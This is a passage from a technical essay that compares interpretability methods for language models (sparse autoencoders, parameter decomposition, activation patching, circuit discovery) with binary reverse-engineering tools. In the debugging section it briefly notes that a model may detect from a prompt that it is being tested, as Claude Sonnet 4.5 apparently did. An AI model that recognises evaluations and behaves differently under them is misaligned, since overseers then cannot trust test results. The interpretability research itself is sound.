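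With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other dictionary. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the problem can largely be solved with the right design. Under a theorem they adapt from signal processing, two dictionaries are the same except for the order and scaling of their columns if both reproduce a sufficiently rich set of examples exactly, using at most $k$ directions per example, and if different sparse combinations always give different vectors. In a test with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 for recovering the true features,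 while standard autoencoders scored 0.63. On activations from real language models, different runs of a TopK autoencoder had an average similarity of about 0.80.

This average isn't comparable to Paulo and Belrose's percentages, because a dictionary can have high average similarity while many individual features fall below the threshold. The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. It assumes a set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary of size $d$, which is 940,800 even for the test's 16 features. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which autoencoders trained on real activations never achieve.

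Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, much as the theorem suggests. When some were far rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

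A different defence is that the unstable features don't matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them had much less effect on GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable directions changed from run to run but spanned largely the same region of activation space, so the autoencoders apparently used different axes for the same region. However, that region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space.

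More recent results depend heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds on the smallest Pythia model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features appeared in all three dictionaries, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. At 256, most features had practically stopped responding to anything, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. At 64, a classifier could predict fairly well from a single run which features would reappear, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were the most likely to reappear, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

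Some researchers change the training to make the dictionaries more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds for standard and TopK autoencoders when the encoder and decoder are aligned. It attributes the reported gains of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to runs that shared a starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones, with almost no loss in reconstruction. But even perfect agreement would not prove that the features are the network's own, because every run might be picking up the same pattern in the text.

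### Comparisons with random networks

A linear-sweep disassembler run on a photograph lists many valid instructions, because nearly any bytes decode as some instruction. Applying sparse autoencoders to a network that has learned nothing tests whether they have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the trained weights with random numbers. A language model described each feature, and the feature's score measured how well a model could use the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

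The features themselves differed, though. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, in early and late layers alike, while those from trained networks became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also separates trained from random networks better than the automatic descriptions do. Autoencoders on a trained model did significantly better on most of the tests that use labelled concepts, though the random model scored higher on one. Random networks pass on much of the structure of their input, so finding readable features in them is less strange than finding instructions in a photograph. Still, it means that a readable feature may reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

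Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder. In their best-performing baseline, every dictionary direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a random starting direction. This baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. On an editing test, which measured whether researchers could change one fact without disturbing others, it scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. They describe their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

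### Looking for units in the weights

A feature corresponds to a variable, and an instruction operates on variables, so even a perfect list of features would not describe the network's operations. Parameter decomposition looks for the operations directly by splitting the weights into parts that the network uses on different inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to search for them there.

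The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into components that each had as many numbers as the whole network and added up to its weights. Training favoured components that were simple, and for each batch of examples the method kept active only the few that contributed most to the output. This took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of products of two vectors:

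$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c U_c\,(V_c \cdot x)$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in the input and writes that amount of the direction $U_c$ to the output. Like `lea eax, [rdi-3]`, it reads from one place and writes to another. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token. To check these estimates, the method switches off a random amount of each piece rated unimportant and measures how much the output changes.

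In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this check stricter. They allow each piece any multiplier $m_c$ between its estimated importance $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and on. They draw multipliers at random, but also search for the combination that does the most damage and train the pieces to withstand it. Other terms in the training objective keep the number of important pieces small, penalise pieces that are needed too often, and keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

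The output has to stay the same whichever unimportant components are switched on or off, because otherwise the method could produce a lookup table. It could create a separate component for each training example, built to give the right output for that example, and treat all the others as unimportant. These components would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly but have no relation to how the network works. The requirement rules this out because the unimportant components would interfere with one another when switched on.

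Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. In a separate comparison, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the method had up to eight times as much capacity. The dictionaries of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation, kept growing with more capacity. This difference is good evidence that the pieces don't split in the way features do.

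Some of the pieces span several of the parts that engineers designed. Many language models have an attention head that attends mainly to the previous token, and researchers usually treat the head as the unit. In this model, a single pair of pieces produced attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the interaction between the two pieces removed that attention in all of those heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand to change the model's predictions of emoticons.

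The decomposition is still a rough description of the whole model. The model's loss on new text is 2.71, and with only the important pieces switched on it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training. The search for damaging combinations also finds them if it runs for long enough. The difference between the original and altered predictions (the KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve on this, but they don't think a good decomposition must withstand every attack, because an attacker can add up tiny random effects from parts of the network that are practically unused.

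This search is interpretability's closest equivalent to TraceBin. If it finds pieces that were marked unimportant but together change the output, the marking was wrong for that input, but if it finds none, it may not have run long enough. TraceBin, however, compares a listing with the instructions the processor executed, and a network has no such record of its units. An analyst can also use the same x86 manual for every x86 program, whereas researchers have to train a new dictionary or decomposition for each network they study. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are therefore only partial analogues of disassembly. They produce candidate units that researchers can test and sometimes use, but they can't establish that the network is built from those units and no others.

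## Which debugging techniques work on a running network?

A disassembler can list every instruction in `billable`, but the listing doesn't show what `edi` held on a particular run or whether the jump was taken. To find out, analysts run the program under a debugger.

A debugger sets a breakpoint on an x86 processor by overwriting the first byte of an instruction with `CC`, which encodes an interrupt. When the processor reaches this byte, the operating system halts the program and hands control to the debugger. The analyst can then read or change any register or memory location and continue one instruction at a time (single-stepping). An analyst who sets a breakpoint on the `lea` in `billable` might find 5 in `edi`, change it to 8, and see the function return 5 instead of 2.

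Halting the program takes too long for code that runs thousands of times, so analysts also insert code that runs without halting it. Frida, a free toolkit, hooks a function by replacing its first instructions with a jump to the analyst's own code, which can log the arguments or change the result. Pin and DynamoRIO can instrument individual instructions. They copy each block of code just before it runs, add the analyst's instructions to the copy, and execute the copy.

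Some faults depend on timing and may not happen again on the next run. The Linux debugger rr records everything that reaches the program from outside, such as file contents and when the program was interrupted. It can then replay exactly the same run as often as the analyst likes.

Taint tracking shows where an input influences a program. The tool labels chosen data, such as bytes received over a network connection, and after each instruction it labels any result computed from labelled data. If a label reaches the target address of a jump, an attacker may be able to control where the program goes next.

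### Reading a network's state

PyTorch, the software in which most researchers run their networks, lets them attach a function called a forward hook to a part of the network. PyTorch runs the hook each time that part produces an output, and the hook can store the output or replace it. TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, names the important points inside a transformer and can store the values at all of them in a single run. Researchers call this activation caching. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses TransformerLens hooks to replace the residual stream at one layer and one token while the model is generating text. The nnsight library offers similar access to PyTorch models in general, including models on remote servers.

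| Analyst's tool | Counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints and single-stepping | Forward hooks, activation caching | Working analogue |
| Function hooks, binary instrumentation | Forward hooks | Working analogue |
| Record and replay | Running the model again on the same tokens | Working analogue |
| Call stack | None | No analogue |
| Taint tracking | Gradients | Partial analogue |

In some ways, networks are easier to debug than programs. Malware often resists debugging by using Windows functions to check for a debugger, searching its own code for the `CC` bytes used as breakpoints, or measuring whether its instructions take unusually long. A network has no such defences. A model may detect from the prompt that someone is testing it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, but storing its activations doesn't change its calculations. Researchers also don't need a recorder like rr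 to replay a run, because the same weights and tokens give the same activations apart from small rounding differences.

The call stack has no counterpart because an ordinary transformer runs every component on every token. (Mixture-of-experts models, which skip some of their MLPs, are a partial exception.) The breakpoints in the Photoshop example were informative because most of them did not trigger. A hook on an attention head triggers on every prompt, so a researcher learns nothing from seeing it trigger.

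A network's values are also harder to interpret than a program's. An analyst who knows that `edi` holds the hours can read a 5 there as five hours, but a cached value of 0.7 in a neuron has no known meaning. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can often mislead, even though they look more readable. Researchers therefore need experiments that work even when they can't interpret the values.

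### Copying a value from another run

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and caches its activations, then runs it on the second prompt but overwrites one activation with its cached value. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every layer, position or component of interest.

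The choice of prompts determines which components patching can reveal. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them cannot reveal the components that recognise English or locations. To find where the model stores the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

Researchers usually call the prompt with the desired behaviour clean and the altered one corrupted. They often measure the result by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much of the clean behaviour a patch restores:

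$$\text{restored effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose that Rome's score is 3 higher than that of Paris in the clean run and 2 lower in the corrupted run. If patching one layer raises the difference from −2 to 1.5, the restored effect is

$$\frac{1.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{3.5}{5} = 0.7$$

The patch has restored 70% of the clean behaviour.

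Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference (the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's) to probabilities, which exaggerate some effects and hide others. Adding 2 to a token's score may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that only damages the model can also increase the logit difference, because it tends to lower the wrong answer's score, which was high in the corrupted run. The patch then appears to help restore the right answer, so they advise checking the two scores separately.

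### Denoising and noising

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour can survive without the clean one. The two can give different answers. Suppose that a component C, which produces the output, depends on two others, A and B:

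| | Denoising one at a time finds | Noising one at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs only one of A and B | A, B and C | C |

If component C needs both A and B, and both are corrupted, restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged because B is still corrupted. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026) says it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that a failed patch doesn't prove a component irrelevant.

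Researchers can also misread a successful patch. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its cached value already reflects both words, so a researcher who stopped there would miss the head.

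Path patching can show how components are connected. An ordinary patch affects everything later in the network, whereas path patching changes the input of one chosen component and leaves the input of the others alone. Suppose that A influences the output and B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act directly while B merely amplifies its effect. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because changing the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits the method to Wang, Goldowsky-Dill and their colleagues. Analysts can do the same to a binary by hooking a function and changing its result for only one caller.

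### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what stops working, much as an analyst might overwrite a function so that it returns immediately. The researcher has to put something in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. But 0 is not a neutral value, and in the parking neuron it would mean that nobody pays.
- Mean ablation uses the average over many inputs. The average may be a value that no single input produces.
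- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt. When a researcher chooses that prompt to differ in one respect, this is the same as noising.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a corrupted prompt in most situations. This lets the researcher change one property while holding others fixed, and it tends to disturb the model less.

### Gradients and taint tracking

A full sweep needs a separate run for every component, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. To patch each neuron at each position of a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, a researcher would need 368,640 runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the results at once. If $M$ is the logit difference and $a$ is an activation, then

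$$M_{\text{patched}} \approx M + (a_{\text{source}} - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial M / \partial a$ measures how fast $M$ changes with $a$. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation, so the whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass. This first-order approximation treats the rest of the network as linear. Researchers use it to pick out promising components and then patch those exactly.

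The parking neuron shows how the approximation goes wrong. At five hours, the output is 2 and the gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that patching in an input of two hours will change the output by −3. The actual change is −2, because ReLU stops the output at zero. Starting from two hours, the gradient is 0, so the formula predicts that patching in five hours will have no effect, but the output rises from 0 to 2.

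Ordinary programs have no such gradient because their inputs and intermediate values are mostly whole numbers, and a comparison can switch the program to entirely different code. Measuring the effect of small changes directly would rarely help. For example, a serial-number check rejects nearly every number, so changing one digit of a wrong guess doesn't show whether the guess is closer.

Taint tracking is the nearest equivalent to the gradient, since it also follows influence through a single run. If an analyst labels `hours` and runs `billable` on 5, the label passes from `edi` to `eax`. On an input of 2, `eax` keeps the constant 0 and has no label, even though the function returned 0 only because of the value of `hours`. Simple taint tracking misses influence that passes through a jump, just as the gradient misses it when ReLU is off.

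Taint tracking labels show only that one value depends on another, not how strongly. In a transformer, each position can draw at least slightly on every earlier token, so almost everything would soon have a label and the labels would be useless. Gradients can do part of the same job, and they also measure how strong each influence is, although only for small changes.

### When later layers compensate

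Patching does not support definitive causal claims, although *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it as a way to make them. One reason is that networks can compensate for the loss of a component. Researchers discovered this while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When they disabled the attention heads that copy the name Mary to the output, other heads did some of the copying instead.

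McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled a whole attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared how much a head adds directly to the right token's score with how much the score falls when the head is disabled. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up for the other 0.3.

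Possibly 30% of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda saw the effect even for heads in the last layer, where only this step follows. For one such head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head's output had been increasing it.

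Heimersheim and Nanda doubt that self-repair usually hides an important component, because the compensation is incomplete. They cite a figure from McGrath and colleagues that it offsets about 70% of the effect, leaving about 30% visible. However, Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

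Programs have backups too, such as a second server to try when the first doesn't respond, but a programmer wrote the backup, and an analyst can find it as a branch in the code. In networks, compensation may be part of normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, even with nothing disabled, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

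*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Its interaction term for a single component is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In the table with A, B and C, let the output be 1 when C works and 0 when it doesn't. If C needs both A and B, noising A has an effect of 1 and denoising it has none, so the interaction is +1. If either is enough, the interaction is −1.

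A researcher who uses only denoising or only noising will miss part of the mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, the head that contributes most to the name task under denoising has an effect of 2.575. Under noising, the more common method, its effect is only 0.294 and it ranks twelfth. Four backup heads also fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. But denoising gives scores near zero to the heads that detect the repeated name.

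The interaction is small when the two prompts are very similar. When only one word changed between singular and plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Similar prompts aren't a complete solution, though. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, the rankings nearly agreed, but both the clean and corrupted prompts then contained a repeated name, and heads that help detect the repetition dropped out of the top ranks.

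### States that never occur

A program often crashes when an analyst writes an impossible value into its memory, but a network produces an answer from any vector, so a researcher gets no such warning. In the car park where customers pay for either hours or nights, copying the hours from one stay into another can produce a stay with both, a combination that never appeared in the network's training data.

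*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but the paper also constructs a small network in which it does harm. The network decides between two classes by adding the outputs of three ReLU units, and the third unit outputs zero for every natural input. The researchers took an input from the second class and added the average difference between the classes. The decision changed to the first class, so the experiment appeared to work, but the entire score of 0.5 came from the third unit, which never contributes to the decision on natural inputs.

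The danger is greater when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, though a positive value would make the model answer Rome. Neither coordinate plays any part in the model's normal answer. Now patch the Louvre's activation along the diagonal direction between the two axes, using the Colosseum as the source:

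$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference in the unused coordinate has changed the dormant one, so the model answers Rome. Copying the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and correctly shown no effect.

Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens in practice. Makelov and colleagues recommended patching subspaces in the residual stream to avoid it, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. The paper also argues that its subspaces are safer because its method chooses them to be independent of one another rather than to make patches succeed.

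### When to trust a patch

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the danger by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful patch had depended on it.

Liu and Chen paid particular attention to distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make patches succeed. In a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of the method's successful patches relied mainly on the planted pathways when these drove neurons outside their natural range. They were patching the residual stream, so working there doesn't remove the danger. On GPT-2, they cut the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways from nearly all to under 5% by penalising directions that led to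 unnatural activity in later layers.

The planted pathways show that this method will use a shortcut if one exists, but not how often ordinary networks contain one, so Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models. After each successful patch, they forced later neurons back into their natural range and checked how much of the decision disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on unnatural activity, and none of the successful patches of the whole activation did. But in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied heavily on unnatural activity when they trained a direction and excluded the most obvious ones.

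These results are reassuring about ordinary patching, but on models with planted pathways the test missed nearly all the false successes in which each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unnatural. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% of those in which single neurons left their range. The test also did not cover pathways that run through attention.

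Some software measures how unusual a patched activation is, as a warning to researchers. The library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an activation's distance from the average with the natural spread in that direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, this measure gave a false success a higher score than a genuine one 28% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and task. Guessing would give 50%. A patch can look normal where the researcher makes it and still cause abnormal activity later in the network.

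Combining several experiments is therefore safer than relying on one. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect holds on new prompts. Researchers should also patch unrelated states as a control. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, for instance, tests whether an activation from a correct answer to a different prompt works just as well. If it does, the original patch was not specific to the question.

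Activation patching is partly analogous to changing a value in a debugger. When an analyst changes `edi` from 5 to 8, they can read the remaining instructions to see why the result changes. Patching measures how much the output changes on the chosen prompts, but researchers need further experiments to establish that the network normally works that way.

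## Can control flow and data flow be recovered from a network?

Patching measures how much one value matters. To follow a whole function, an analyst usually wants to know the orders in which its instructions can run and how values move through it.

### Jumps and jump tables

A control-flow graph maps the possible orders. To build one, a tool starts a new basic block after every jump and at every instruction that a jump can reach, then draws an edge from each block to every block that can run next. The function `billable` has three blocks:

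```
A    xor eax, eax;  cmp edi, 3;  jle C      next: B or C
B    lea eax, [rdi-3]                       next: C
C    ret
```

The tool can draw these edges because `jle` contains the distance of its jump, which an indirect jump does not. Compilers produce indirect jumps for `switch` statements, callbacks and C++ virtual functions, according to *No Bit Left Behind* (2026). No general method can find their exact targets. A program could carry out any computation and jump to a certain address only if the computation finishes. A tool that always found the right targets could therefore predict whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. If a tool that modifies binaries misses an edge, the modified program runs correctly until it reaches that edge and then fails.

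Many indirect jumps are simple, though. For a long `switch`, compilers often store the addresses of the cases in a jump table. Suppose a car park has four tariffs, numbered 0 to 3, and its 32-bit program contains this code:

```
cmp  eax, 3              compare the tariff with 3
ja   default             if it is above 3, go to the default case
jmp  [table + eax*4]     go to the address stored at this place in the table
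```

Value-set analysis, which Balakrishnan developed under Reps, computes for each register and memory location a set that includes every value it can hold at a given point. Before the comparison, `eax` could hold any value. If the program reaches `jmp`, `eax` must be 0, 1, 2 or 3 (`ja` treats negative numbers as very large ones), so `eax*4` must be 0, 4, 8 or 12. In the notation of *Relations, Constraints and Abstractions* (2009), this set is 4[0,12], meaning steps of 4 from 0 to 12. The tool reads the four addresses at these offsets and adds an edge to each. The set can be too large. If the program only uses offsets 0, 4 and 12, the notation still has to include 8, so the graph gets an edge that the program never takes.

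Disassemblers restrict this analysis. Pang and colleagues found that Dyninst goes back through at most 50 assignments from the table index, and angr through at most three levels of basic blocks, to save time. Ghidra discards any table whose index could exceed 1,024 to avoid false edges. *Efficient Binary-Level Coverage Analysis* (2020) executes only the instructions that compute the target. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) explains that indirect calls are harder to resolve in stripped binaries because the types that would narrow down the candidates are gone.

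### Where values go

A def-use chain links each instruction that writes a value to the instructions that may read it. In `billable`, the caller writes `edi`, and `cmp` and `lea` read it. Both `xor` and `lea` write `eax`, and either value can reach the `ret`.

Cross-references list every place in the binary that refers to a function, string or variable at a given fixed address. To find these references, a tool has to guess which numbers in the file are addresses. Compilers usually store addresses at regular intervals, but Pang and colleagues counted around 600 that were not stored this way. The tool angr checks every position to catch them, which causes nearly 60% of its false positives.

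A backward slice contains every instruction that could have influenced a value at a chosen point. The slicing tool follows the def-use chains backward and includes the jumps that determine whether each instruction runs. A static slice covers all inputs, while a dynamic slice covers one run. For the return value of `billable`, the static slice contains every instruction before the `ret`. On an input of 5, the dynamic slice omits `xor`, because `lea` overwrites its zero. On an input of 2, it omits `lea`, which never runs.

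If the tool has tracked every dependency, the analyst can delete everything outside the slice and get the same result for that input, but not necessarily for others. Without `xor`, the function still returns 2 for an input of five hours, but for an input of two hours it returns whatever `eax` held before.

Decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra use both maps. After recovering the control flow, analysing the data flow and inferring types, they turn the graph into loops and conditionals (Abusabha and Hwang, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, 2026). This step, called structuring, matches patterns in the graph. An edge back to an earlier block usually means a loop. In `billable`, block A leads to C either directly or through B, so B is the body of an `if`. Where no pattern fits, the decompiler writes a `goto`. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) classified 394 studies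 in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* and found that structuring still relies mainly on classical algorithms. Researchers have used machine learning more for recovering names and tidying the output than for structuring.

### A program without jumps

An ordinary transformer runs every component on every token, so its control-flow graph is a single block. The graph is trivial to recover, and structuring has no analogue because there are no branches or loops to structure. The only loop is outside the network, in the software that appends each new token to the text and runs the network again.

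A network's conditional behaviour is in the values it computes. ReLU lets a number through or blocks it, much as `jle` does. Attention weights determine which earlier positions a head reads from, which resembles reading memory at a computed address. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the few MLPs that process each token. This is the closest thing to a real jump, and researchers can record which experts the router picks. But they can't read a condition such as "more than three hours" from any of these mechanisms without first working out what the values represent.

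The counterpart of value-set analysis is bound propagation. If the parking neuron's input is between 0 and 5, its output must be between 0 and 2. In a large network these ranges tend to widen at every layer, because the calculation allows for worst cases that may never occur together.

The network's data flow is also known, but there is far too much of it, because nearly every component depends on all the components before it. At the level of attention heads and MLPs, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections, and a static slice of its output would contain nearly all of them.

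Researchers therefore look for the connections that matter for one behaviour on chosen prompts. This method, called circuit discovery, is the counterpart of dynamic slicing in software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) had already used that term in the title of *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

The best-known circuit performs the name task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called indirect object identification. The prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, and GPT-2 Small should answer "Mary". The model scores the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers worked backward from the output with path patching, replacing a head's contribution with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names.

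Three late heads write the answer by attending from the last position mostly to "Mary" and copying the name. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by feeding names through each head's matrices. For these three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

They then patched the inputs of these name movers and found four earlier heads that make the name movers attend less to "John". These four depend on heads that detect the second "John". The detecting heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name, as a program might pass a pointer. The algorithm is to find the repeated name, ignore it and copy the other one. The researchers had to write this summary themselves, whereas a decompiler produces its `if` automatically.

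The whole circuit has 26 heads, including backups that take over when others fail, and uses 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position. With all other heads set to their average values, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and the model failed the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

They also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike. The two did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A circuit can also closely match the model in normal operation and still be missing parts. A smaller circuit without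 the backup heads missed the full model's logit difference by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit that included them, but the simpler removal tests easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. When another sentence mentioned Mary again, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 Small wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

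### Pruning automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph $G$, and call the part still in use $H$.
2. Go to the output and take one of its incoming edges. Replace the value on this edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
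3. Measure how much further the predictions have moved from those of the full model. Delete the edge for good if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

4. Repeat this for the node's other incoming edges, then move back through the network to the inputs.

On a task where GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted values. ACDC did badly on two tiny networks built to run known algorithms, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges also affected the outcome.

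ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, avoids this by applying attribution patching to edges. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ and a metric $M$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores. The method has the same errors as attribution patching, and EAP-IG reduces them by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. When the parking neuron's input changes from two hours to five, evenly spaced points at 2.6, 3.2, 3.8, 4.4 and 5 hours have gradients of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average of 0.8 by the change of 3 gives an estimated increase of 2.4, whereas using only the gradient at two hours gives an estimate of zero. The true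 increase is 2, and the estimate approaches it as more points are used. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

### Which method finds the best circuit?

To compare such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and four language models. They replace everything outside a circuit $C$ with activations from a counterfactual prompt and measure the logit difference $m$. Faithfulness is then

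$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

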